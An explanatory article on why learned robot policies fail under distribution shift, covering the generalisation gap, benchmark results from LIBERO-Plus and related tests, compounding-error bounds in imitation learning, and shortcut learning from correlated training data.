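# Why robots that work well in one setting struggle in new places and among new people

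## What does it mean for a robot to generalise?

A robot generalises when it succeeds at a task in conditions that its makers did not program or train it for. The conditions may differ slightly (a cup a few centimetres from its usual place, a lamp switched off) or a great deal (another family's kitchen, a city where people drive on the other side of the road). Robots have worked well for decades in factories, where engineers control almost everything around the machine, but they work less consistently elsewhere. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), still lists generalisation among the open problems.

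### A missing rule and missing data

A technician teaches a factory arm to pick metal brackets from a tray by guiding it. She moves the arm to the bracket, closes the gripper, moves the arm to a box and opens the gripper, while the controller records each position. In production, the arm replays the recording. If the tray is later placed 3 cm to the left, the gripper still closes at the recorded position and misses the bracket.

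*Robot Programming*, an early article from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that guiding gives the robot a single fixed sequence, with no loops, conditionals or computations. The program doesn't measure where the bracket is, so it can't respond when the bracket moves. Quality Magazine's *A Vision Guided Robotics Primer* describes the arm as travelling "blindly but repeatably to a known position".

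Factories mostly cope by keeping everything in a fixed place. Sprovieri (2004), in the trade-press column *X-Y-Z*, calls it a truism of automated assembly that a robot is only as good as the fixture holding the parts. The other remedy is to add the missing rule. A camera finds the bracket, the program computes how far it is from its usual place, and the arm adds that offset to the stored coordinates. The tray can then sit anywhere the camera covers, but somebody will have to write another rule for a bracket lying upside down.

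A learned policy fails under different conditions. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a mobile robot that picked up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from among other objects on a cabinet top. The robot used a neural network rather than preset coordinates. The network had learned from more than 115,000 human-collected demonstrations, and the robot's base had started from a different spot each time. An offset of 3 cm hardly matters to a policy like that, because its training included cans at many distances and angles. But the camera in the robot's head had kept the same orientation throughout the demonstrations, and when the researchers turned the head, the success rate fell by half, even though the same reach would still have lifted the can.

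An engineer can read the factory arm's program and find the missing rule. The learned policy's problem is missing data, which can't be found by reading the neural network in the same way. Its makers have to work out which variation the demonstrations left out, often after the robot has failed.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) supports the "lacks data" diagnosis fairly directly. It compared two policies that did about equally well in the familiar setting. The first had learned from 50 human demonstrations. The second had started from a single demonstration and improved by trial and error, so its experience stayed close to that one example. When the researchers displaced the objects, the second policy did worse. To test whether the network's design was the cause, they retrained the pretrained base policy on 50 of the second policy's successful runs. The difference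 remained, which suggests that it came from the situations and movements the data covered. A different training curriculum later closed much of the gap without any further human demonstrations, so the missing experience does not have to come from people.

A policy that has learned to grasp mugs may fail on a bowl, which needs a different grip. Saying that the robot "lacks data" is only shorthand for this kind of problem. Mehta and colleagues leave open whether more varied data would fix such failures or whether robots need models that reason more explicitly about objects and actions.

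### The basic terms

A policy is the program, hand-written or learned, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For the bracket-picking arm, it is the recorded sequence. For a learning robot, it is usually a neural network. The standard notation is π(a | h, c), the probability that the robot takes action a given the history h of its sensor readings and a context c, such as an instruction.

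Imitation learning means training a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log π(a* | h, c), where a* is the action the human demonstrator took. This makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible in the situations where people demonstrated them. The formula has no term for other situations, so the network's output in them depends on how the learned pattern happens to extend, and this is where most of the trouble with learned robots begins. The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

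Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Their builders usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on robot recordings, hoping that its earlier learning will carry over to physical tasks. It does so only partly, and Mehta and colleagues identify the scarcity of varied, high-quality recordings of robot actions as a frequent bottleneck.

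The training distribution is the range of situations in a robot's training data and how often each one appears. Frequency matters because a robot may learn almost nothing about glass-topped tables if only one of its ten thousand training demonstrations includes one. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a robot trained on and those it now encounters. Researchers call familiar situations "in distribution" and unfamiliar ones "out of distribution".

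In zero-shot transfer, a robot must cope with a new setting without any further training there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the ways of achieving this into two groups. Developers can widen the training until the new setting resembles another variation of it, or they can build methods that handle the remaining difference between the two.

### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of how much a robot loses under a shift is the generalisation gap, its success rate in familiar settings minus its success rate in new ones:

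G(π) = E_train[S(π, c)] − E_new[S(π, c)]

Here c is a setting, S(π, c) is 1 if policy π succeeds on an attempt in that setting and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over many settings and attempts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the more general version, which uses expected total reward instead of success. The two formulas agree when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

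The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a simulated test for robot arms. The company trained four policies on demonstrations from a simulated green-screen booth. It then tested them in conditions similar to those in training and in new ones, with different backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces and, for some tasks, different objects, instructions, grippers or camera positions. The best policy, one of the company's own, succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones. Its generalisation gap is the difference, 19.6 percentage points, which is more than a third of its success rate under familiar conditions.

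That figure was measured in simulation. X Square Robot compared simulated and physical results for one policy on eight tasks and found a correlation of 0.74 between the success rates. This is strong enough to take the gap seriously, though a real arm may produce a different number.

A small gap can mean that a policy does badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. On the reasoning tasks in the *X2Real Technical Report*, a policy called DreamZero fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, a gap of about 2 points, while the best policy fell from 67.9% to 36.4%, a gap of more than 31. Gaps can even be negative. Another policy did 20 points better on a spoon task in the new conditions, either through luck or because those conditions happened to be easier. Kirk and colleagues sensibly recommend giving the success rate in the new setting first and the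 gap as a supplement.

The gap also depends on how far the tester moves things. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a tester who shifts an object only slightly could conclude that position does not matter. A gap therefore describes a policy under two particular sets of conditions and should not be quoted as a fixed property of the robot. The averages are also estimates from a limited number of trials. Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials in each condition on their physical robot, so one extra failure changed that condition's success rate by about 8 percentage points.

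### What can change

Distribution shift covers changes as different as a darker room and a heavier saucepan. Kirk and colleagues sort these changes by which part of the mathematical description of the task they affect. A new setting can alter the sensor readings, the state in which an attempt starts, how the world responds to an action, or what counts as success. In their example of driving a car, darkness or bad weather changes the camera image, another location changes the starting state, another road surface changes how the car responds, and another destination changes the goal.

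For robot arms, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, classifying changes by which of the policy's inputs or required outputs they affect. A change is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. Repainting the sink is purely visual, while changing an object's weight but not its appearance is purely behavioural. A change can also belong to several categories, as when swapping a carrot for a zucchini alters the image, the instruction and the grip. The taxonomy lists 22 more specific kinds of change under these headings, none of which covers how other people in the room behave or what they expect.

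A kitchen can look new and still demand nothing new from the arm. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, turn this into a test against the training data. Given a new task, they look for a demonstration that matches it:

- If some demonstration shows much the same scene, and the movements recorded in it are right for the new task, the task is in distribution.
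- If there is no such demonstration, but the movements in at least one would still be right, the task requires visual generalisation.
- If no recorded movements would be right, it requires behavioural generalisation.

One example is a robot putting a lemon on a plate. If the training data includes the same scene in slightly different light, the task is in distribution. If the nearest demonstrations have extra objects on the table, the robot must generalise visually. If the lemon and plate were elsewhere in every demonstration, it must generalise behaviourally, because its arm has to follow a path that no demonstration recorded.

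Under this definition, the same kitchen can require different kinds of generalisation from two robots, depending on what each was trained on. A report that a robot worked in an unseen kitchen is hard to interpret without knowing whether the countertop was a new colour or the whole layout was new. The definition also helps explain the Pepsi can example. Moving the can 3 cm requires a different reach, but the demonstrations included many different reaches, so the task stays in distribution. Turning the camera is a visual shift, and it halved the success rate, so a shift classed as visual can still be hard for a robot to handle.

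The test can be hard to apply. In the 2026 paper, AI models that interpret images compared new tasks with stored demonstrations. The most accurate model sorted 92.5% of pick-and-place tasks correctly, but the best result on folding a dress was 64.3%, partly because a slightly larger dress looks much like the original in a photograph. The method also relies on the first image and the instruction, so it can miss differences that appear only after the arm starts working, for example when a part has to fit a tight hole.

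### From the training kitchen to a stranger's home

Suppose a household robot has learned to clear up after meals in one kitchen, from demonstrations by the people who work there. Its owner then sends it to a new family with no further training. The table lists some of the changes and whether the movements it learned would still be right.

| What changes | In the stranger's home | Are the old movements still right? |
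|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A dark counter instead of a white one, lamplight instead of daylight, patterned mugs, a crowded shelf in the background | Yes; the robot must generalise visually |
| Geometry and physics | A higher counter, a narrower gap beside the table, a heavier pan, a drawer that sticks | Roughly, but the path or the force must change |
| The action required | A sliding cupboard door instead of a hinged one, a tap with a lever instead of a knob | No; the robot needs a different kind of movement |
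| The instruction | "Pop the mugs away" instead of "put the cups in the cupboard", or a request in another language | Yes, if only the wording differs; no, if the family wants something new |
| What people do and expect | A toddler crossing the floor, a grandmother who wants plates left until everyone has finished, a rule that the blue sponge is only for the sink | Perhaps physically, though the family may still count the result as a failure |

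The rows overlap, and a real move involves all of them at once. They also differ in how much a camera can reveal. A camera shows the dark counter, but the robot can feel the weight of the pan only when the arm lifts it, and it may not learn the rule about the sponge until somebody complains.

The last row fits the existing schemes least well. Part of it resembles a test in *SC3-Eval* (2026), where a robot that had learned to clear a table had to do the job in "reverse". The workspace, objects and instruction template stayed the same, and only the destination of each object changed. A family that composts its leftovers poses much the same problem, except that nobody may think to tell the robot about the difference. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the reward has changed, and their survey describes variation in the reward as underexplored.

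People also move and react while the robot is working. Kirk and colleagues' definition holds a setting fixed for the length of an attempt, which suits objects that stay still, such as a counter, better than it suits people. Mathematically, other people can be treated as part of how the world responds to the robot's actions. But their survey leaves out the problem of new team-mates, because the methods for it tend to be quite different and explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from others who make their own choices.

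## How far does performance fall when the scene changes slightly?

A robot policy is brittle if small changes to a scene make it fail much more often. Testers usually measure brittleness by changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the camera position, and recording how far performance drops, which is called the generalisation gap. Most of these tests run in simulation, where a computer can repeat an attempt thousands of times and keep everything else the same.

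Many tests of small scene changes start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Recent models succeed in almost every attempt when nothing changes. *NF-VLA* (2026), for instance, reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 98.35%.

### Seven changes to a familiar scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and model variants that had learned the LIBERO tasks, without further training, after altering the scenes in seven ways. The researchers moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, gave the table and walls new textures, blurred or fogged the images, and added or moved objects. The table gives success rates (%) for four of the models under five of the changes.

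| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Reworded instruction | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

On the unchanged tasks, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA score within three points of each other, and π0-Fast scores lower than all three. When the camera is moved, the first three models' scores range from 4.3% to 59.7%, and π0-Fast scores highest of the four. Scores on the standard test are therefore a poor predictor of which model will work well from a new viewpoint.

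The two most damaging changes were moving the camera, which changes only what the robot sees, and giving the robot a new starting pose, which also changes how it must move. New lighting and backgrounds usually did less harm, but the older OpenVLA's performance fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting.

A move to another room changes several things at once, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts for each pair. The model succeeded 85.75% of the time with only a new background and 57.3% with only a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed about 49% of the time with both changes (0.8575 × 0.573), but the measured rate was 37.7%. All 15 pairs came out below the product of their separate rates, so testing one change at a time overestimates performance after a real move.

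### Blank instructions, moved targets and black cameras

Rewording the instructions reduced some models' performance surprisingly little. Fei and colleagues suspected that these models were barely using the instructions, so they ran OpenVLA-OFT with the instruction left blank. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks, in which the arm has to fetch a named item, and fell significantly only on the long, multi-step tasks.

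The researchers then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it. Success dropped almost to zero. When the new instruction asked for the butter, the arm picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task. A policy that repeats the original task regardless of the instruction will pass a test that only rewords the instruction. The researchers ran the swap on the group of tasks where the problem looked worst, so the near-zero result is not an average for all of LIBERO.

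In another test, adding extra objects to the table made little difference to how often π0, π0-Fast and three other models succeeded, but moving the target object lowered their success a good deal. The models apparently relied on the target being roughly where it had been in training.

In the last of these tests, the researchers blacked out the camera images. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every image, so the models did depend on the cameras. But when they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera is close to the object, so a change in the room's lighting alters its picture less, which probably explains much of the apparent tolerance of new lighting. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost between 50 and 72 percentage points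 when the lighting changed.

### Scores of newer models

These results describe models released by 2025. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the work at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, they still reported results for ten models and a fall in performance from 95% to below 30%. They have also published the test as a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and developers of newer models now report scores on it.

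The best scores have risen a long way. Among the models in the original paper, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest overall score without training on altered scenes, at 69.6%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% under the same restriction and *StellaVLA* (2026) 85.1%. The overall figures conceal quite different weaknesses, as the results from *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) show (success rates in %):

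| Model | Overall | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |

The scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT differ a little from those in the first table because, before finalizing the public benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most models could solve. Removing these tasks leaves more room to compare models, but as a result the overall score does not estimate how often a robot would fail after a randomly chosen change.

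Which changes are hard depends partly on the model. A new starting pose made π0 fail almost completely but is only a partial weakness in newer models. The model in *Leap-VLA* has nearly the same overall score as OpenVLA-OFT but does much better with a moved camera and much worse in new lighting. It also solved 53.3% of the tasks in the benchmark's hardest category, which none of four earlier models could solve, yet failed on almost a fifth of those in the easiest category, which all four had solved.

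Some published scores can't be compared with zero-shot scores because the models had already trained on similar altered scenes. In *ZimaBlue*, training on the benchmark's own training set raised the moved-camera score from 58.1% to 95.4%. Fei and colleagues had seen the same effect when they gave a variant of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 extra demonstrations, which included altered camera angles but no altered starting poses. Its moved-camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score for new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

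Even zero-shot scores are not always comparable. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested its own models on a 15% sample of the benchmark, 1,506 tasks with one attempt at each. A difference of a point or two between papers may not reflect a real difference in performance.

### Tests on physical robots

Physical tests are slower because somebody has to reset the room after each attempt, but they show whether a current model also struggles outside a simulator. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot pick up a box from a bed, carry it to a table and put it down. They compared their system with π0.5, a successor to π0, after training both on the same 120 demonstrations. Each score is an average over ten runs, with credit for completing part of the task.

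When the researchers moved the table 30 cm, π0.5's performance fell 30 percentage points, from 70.0% to 40.0%, while their own system's fell 13.3 points. Using a smaller box lowered π0.5's performance by 20 points and their system's by 10. Dimming the lights lowered π0.5's by 10 points and their system's by 3.3. In a separate laundry task, placing an unfamiliar office chair near the robot's path lowered both systems' performance by 26.7 points.

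The researchers were testing a rival model, π0.5, although they built their own system on it and started from its pretrained weights. The settings they chose for π0.5 could greatly affect its score. When they let it refine each batch of movements 30 times instead of 10, its score on the unchanged box task dropped from 70% to 30%, possibly because the robot reacted more slowly. They used the better setting in the comparison above. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that moving a table can lower a capable model's performance than that the new system is more robust by any particular margin.

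Guo et al. (2026), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, compared their method with π0 on a physical arm under four types of disturbance. Their method beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points when it had only 25 demonstrations to learn from, and by 30 points when demonstrations were plentiful.

The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* describes a smaller test in which a physical robot picked up cookies. Its success rate fell from 66.7% to 26.7% with either a new background or a moved camera, and to 40.0% with a new starting pose. Changing the starting pose had been among the most damaging changes in simulation, but it did less damage than most in this test, which the researchers attribute to the variety of starting poses in the training data. The results for each difficulty level differ by multiples of 20 points, which suggests about five runs per level.

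If a robot succeeds in seven runs out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). The simulated benchmark has 1,599 moved-camera tasks, so its margin of error is at most about 2.5 points either way. Physical tests can reliably detect large losses, such as the halving that Xie and colleagues found when they turned their robot's head, but they can't rank two systems that are ten points apart.

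### Wrong object or failed grasp?

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that reached for the wrong object from one that dropped the right one. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed simulated tests to separate these two failures. Every scene contains several objects and several places to put them, so a policy can't identify the task from the picture alone.

The researchers trained policies for a single arm on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. They then tested familiar tasks, new positions, new examples of familiar objects, new combinations of familiar steps, and entirely new categories of object. They counted an attempt as a wrong task if the robot failed at what the instruction asked but completed another possible task in the scene. If S is the rate of correct tasks and D the rate of wrong ones, the language-following rate is

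L = S / (S + D)

This is the share of completed tasks that were the right ones. The best of the trained policies, π0.5, produced these results:

| Test | Success rate (%) | Language-following rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8 | 87.6 |
| New positions | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4 | 76.9 |
| New combinations of steps | 46.7 | 81.5 |
| New categories of object | 26.4 | 44.1 |

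The score for new positions is higher than the score for familiar tasks only because the new-position test uses a different set of ten tasks. When the researchers compared matching tasks, most policies did worse in the new positions, though π0.5's score fell relatively little.

Performance fell most with new categories of object, and the language-following rate helps to explain why. Using both figures, the formula gives a D of about 33%, so the robot completed a wrong task more often than the right one. On familiar tasks, D was only about 9%. The robot could often still grasp and place something, but it had not matched the unfamiliar name to the right object.

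In a second set of tests, which used two arms, π0.5 succeeded in 48.7% of attempts overall but only 18.6% with new categories. Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose AI model, which moved the robot's grippers through software tools. Without any training on these tasks, it succeeded in 52.4% of attempts with the new categories and 41.2% on the tasks that were familiar to the other policies. It succeeded in only 13.1% of attempts with objects that have moving parts, such as doors and drawers. Current AI therefore seems able to recognise unfamiliar objects, but the trained robot policies make poor use of that ability. The general-purpose model's scores are less certain because it had only 10 attempts at each task, while the other policies had 50.

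In the two-arm tests, the researchers also moved the objects so that the other arm had to do the work, a change that isn't possible with a single arm. Most policies still did fairly well at simple picking and placing, but performance fell much more when the task involved a part that swings or slides.

### What the tests can and can't measure

Many of the changes in these benchmarks are more than slight. According to the *LIBERO-Plus* supplement, the camera could swing 15° to 75° around the scene, move up to twice as far away, or turn on the spot by 2° to 10°. A 75° swing gives almost a side view. π0's headline score of 15.8% pools all of these changes, so it is a poor guide to what happens if somebody nudges the camera. *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses progressively harder levels, which are better suited to showing where performance starts to fall.

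How realistic a change is also depends on the robot. A laboratory arm with a camera on a fixed stand may never see its table from another side, whereas a household robot gets a new view each time it stops at the counter. A new starting pose may matter less in practice, since many robots can return to a standard pose before they begin. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) focuses on differences in hardware setup, including the camera position, table height and placement of the robot's base. On its long tasks, the model LingBot-VA fell from 95.0% to 36.4% after a fairly severe change of camera position.

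Wilcox and colleagues checked how well simulated results carry over to physical robots by comparing their ranking of five methods from simulation with one from RoboArena, where people judge robot policies without knowing which is which. The two rankings broadly agreed, which suggests that simulation can help developers choose between methods. However, policies trained on recordings from physical robots did so badly in the simulator that the researchers couldn't rank them.

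Scoring can also hide failures, because most benchmarks check only where the objects are at the end. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the two best entries in a 2025 competition on simulated household chores. The competition's score was the fraction of a task's goals met when the robot stopped. In one example, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, and it scored 0.75 even though it had dropped the mixer on the way. The paper's stricter score gives no credit for a goal if the robot dropped, mishandled or tipped over the object, which reduced the result to 0.50.

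Across 20 tasks, the stricter score lowered the winning entry's average only from 0.256 to 0.239, which understates the problem. The robot mishandled at least one target object on 17 tasks, but it often failed to meet the goal anyway, so it had no credit to lose. As robots get better at finishing tasks, rough handling should account for more of the difference between the two scores.

Eight robotics experts also watched 500 recordings of the winning entry. Failed grasps were the most common problem, and the robot often collided with furniture and other objects. In some runs it mixed up its tasks, putting a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. A final score would count these errors as unmet goals, just as it would if the robot had never moved.

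Rasouli and colleagues then reran the winning entry with its published weights and the same random seeds, and on three tasks the scores differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that the simulator renders light and shadow slightly differently each time, though they did not isolate the cause. Many of the losses that other studies attribute to a moved table or a new background are no larger than this, so testers also need to repeat the unchanged condition before concluding that a change in the scene lowered the score.

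## Why does a small change end in a failed task?

Moving a lamp or turning a camera rarely makes a task impossible. But a robot acts many times in one attempt, and each action affects what it senses next, so one poor movement can lead to many more. The policy may also have learned to respond to the wrong feature of the scene. Even when the robot moves toward the right object, it may fail to grasp it.

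### How small errors build up

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put cups on a shelf by copying people, and it moves 1 cm too far to the left. Its wrist camera now shows the cup from an angle that no demonstration included, because the people never made that mistake. The next movement is less reliable and may take the gripper further off course. After a few more steps, the arm is in a position that its training barely covers. Researchers call this compounding error.

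Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to a false assumption. Standard training methods assume that a policy will meet the same range of situations in use as in training, but a robot's own actions help to determine what it meets. They showed that this leads to a bound on the policy's extra errors that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

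J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J(π) is the policy's expected total cost (each step costs between 0 and 1), and π* is the expert who gave the demonstrations. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

The policy could first depart from the expert's behaviour at any of T steps, so the chance that it ever departs is at most Tε. After that, it may face situations its training never covered. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and at most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε. Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth, so a better proof could not remove the square.

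For example, if a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, the chance that it is in error at step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps in error. If the robot recovers at once, the average is only 1 step (100 × 0.01). The table gives the average number of steps in error for tasks of different lengths.

| Length of task (steps) | Never recovers | Recovers at once |
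|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2.0 |

If a robot doesn't recover from its errors, doubling a short task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the time it spends in error. The growth slows in longer tasks because that time can't exceed the length of the task.

The same arithmetic shows how a slight change to a scene could make a whole task fail. Suppose dimmer light raises the chance of a slip from 0.1% to 1% per step. The policy still gets 99% of steps right, but its chance of completing 100 steps without a slip falls from 90% to 37%.

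Recovery changes the bound to

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always put things right within five steps, u would be about 5, and the 100-step example would have an expected extra cost of at most 5. The growth is now linear in T. But ε has a different meaning in this formula. It is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and a set of flawless demonstrations gives no reason to expect that rate to be low.

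Demonstrations of recovery help because they include the right action for a gripper that is already 1 cm off course. Ross and colleagues collect such examples with a method called DAgger. The policy controls the robot, and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. The policy then trains on all the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The method did better than earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

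Even the expert cannot recover from some mistakes. If the robot drops and breaks a glass, every remaining step may count as a failure. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

### Errors in continuous movement

Counting wrong actions makes sense when a policy chooses from a short list, such as the buttons on a game controller. But a robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so a copied movement almost never matches the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore looked at how far the copied path strays from the expert's.

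In some tasks, a copied policy's error provably grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a knock fades by itself, and even when both the expert and the copied policy are smooth (similar situations produce similar actions) and deterministic (nothing is left to chance).

The proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't show which system the robot is in, and the feedback that steadies one system destabilises the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise at least one of the systems.

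In a simulation of one such system, ordinary imitation learning strayed far from the expert's path. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions in a row before checking its sensors again. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and doing nothing eventually outperformed all the learned policies.

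The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that a typical arm's errors grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation can avoid this growth if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In unstable systems, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

Many current VLAs already produce their actions in batches, using a technique related to diffusion. They still fail when a scene changes, so compounding error probably isn't the whole explanation.

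### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not what makes the action right. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately created one by further training the model π0 on two sets of demonstrations from a physical arm. One set paired camera position A with one instruction, and the other paired position B with another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in position A, the arm carried out the first instruction.

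The policy could reproduce every demonstration equally well by following the instruction or by responding to the camera position. A thousand more demonstrations with the same pairings of instruction and camera position would still fit both rules. To separate the rules, the training data must include cases where the camera position does not determine the task.

Researchers also call this problem causal confusion, because the policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the right action for its cause. Suppose human demonstrators always slow the arm down just before closing the gripper. A policy that can sense the arm's speed might learn to close the gripper whenever the arm is slow. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it might slow the arm in mid-air and close the gripper on nothing. The shortcut causes this first error, and compounding error can make the result worse.

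Xing and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. They call the factors that determine the right action u and the irrelevant factors v. A shortcut can arise when the two are statistically dependent in the training data, so that p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no values of u or v, they measure this dependence as

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

Ī is 0 when v gives no information about u and 1 when each determines the other. C is the total variety of u and v within the two sets, measured in bits. In the camera experiment, each set had only one camera position and one instruction, so C was 0 and Ī was 1. If each set had four equally common camera positions and four equally common instructions, C would be 8 and Ī would fall to 1/3. Duplicating the demonstrations would leave C unchanged. More variety within each set weakens the dependence between u and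 v, but removing it completely requires the sets to overlap.

To create an overlap, the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera positions. On the swapped pairings of camera and instruction, the success rate rose from 20% to 75%, and the arm stopped carrying out the wrong task. None of the new demonstrations showed either original task from the other camera, so they apparently helped by showing one task that stayed the same when the camera position changed. This experiment isolates the shortcut well because the arm and the original tasks did not change.

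Adding variety to the training data can also make a shortcut worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. A small VLA's success rate on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task more precisely.

Policies trained on far more data have similar problems. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot recordings that different groups made in their own settings. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on it to "put the spoon on the towel", an instruction from one part of the collection. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in another part. The researchers did not establish exactly which cues caused this. They suspect that the policies relied on the images because the parts of the collection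 differ more in appearance than in the wording of their instructions.

### When an object's usual place becomes the cue

An object's position can also act as a shortcut, for example if the apple is always on the left of the table in the demonstrations. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube on a simulated table and had an arm grasp whichever one the instruction named. They gradually widened the area where the objects could appear and retrained the policies each time. The table shows the results for SmolVLA, a small VLA, as percentages of 100 attempts.

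| Where each object could appear | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| In its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| In its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the 35 × 50 cm table | 2 | 12 | 4 |

As long as each object stayed in its own region, the arm nearly always ended within 5 cm of the right object. It could do this by going to the region that matched the object's name, without recognising the object.

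Another test put familiar objects in familiar regions, but in new combinations. During training, each object appeared in three of five small regions, and in the test it appeared in the other two. The policy's success rate fell from 44% to 0%, and the share of attempts that ended near the named object fell from 100% to 2%. It still grasped some object in 31% of attempts, compared with 57% before. The regions were as small as in the easiest version of the task, so the failures were probably caused by the new combinations rather than a harder reach.

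When objects could appear anywhere, position was no longer a useful cue. But increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA's success rate at 1% to 2%, and the larger model π0.5 rose only from 4% to 6%. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can grasp but can't connect the instruction to the right object. The evidence for this is weaker than in the test with new combinations, because SmolVLA succeeded in just 15% of attempts even with only one object on the table. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in finding and grasping an object at all.

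The training method may also have lowered π0.5's scores, since the researchers kept its image-processing network fixed and trained only the part that produces actions. The model did far better with new positions in tests by Wilcox and colleagues, so its very low scores here may not be typical.

### Reaching for the right object but failing to use it

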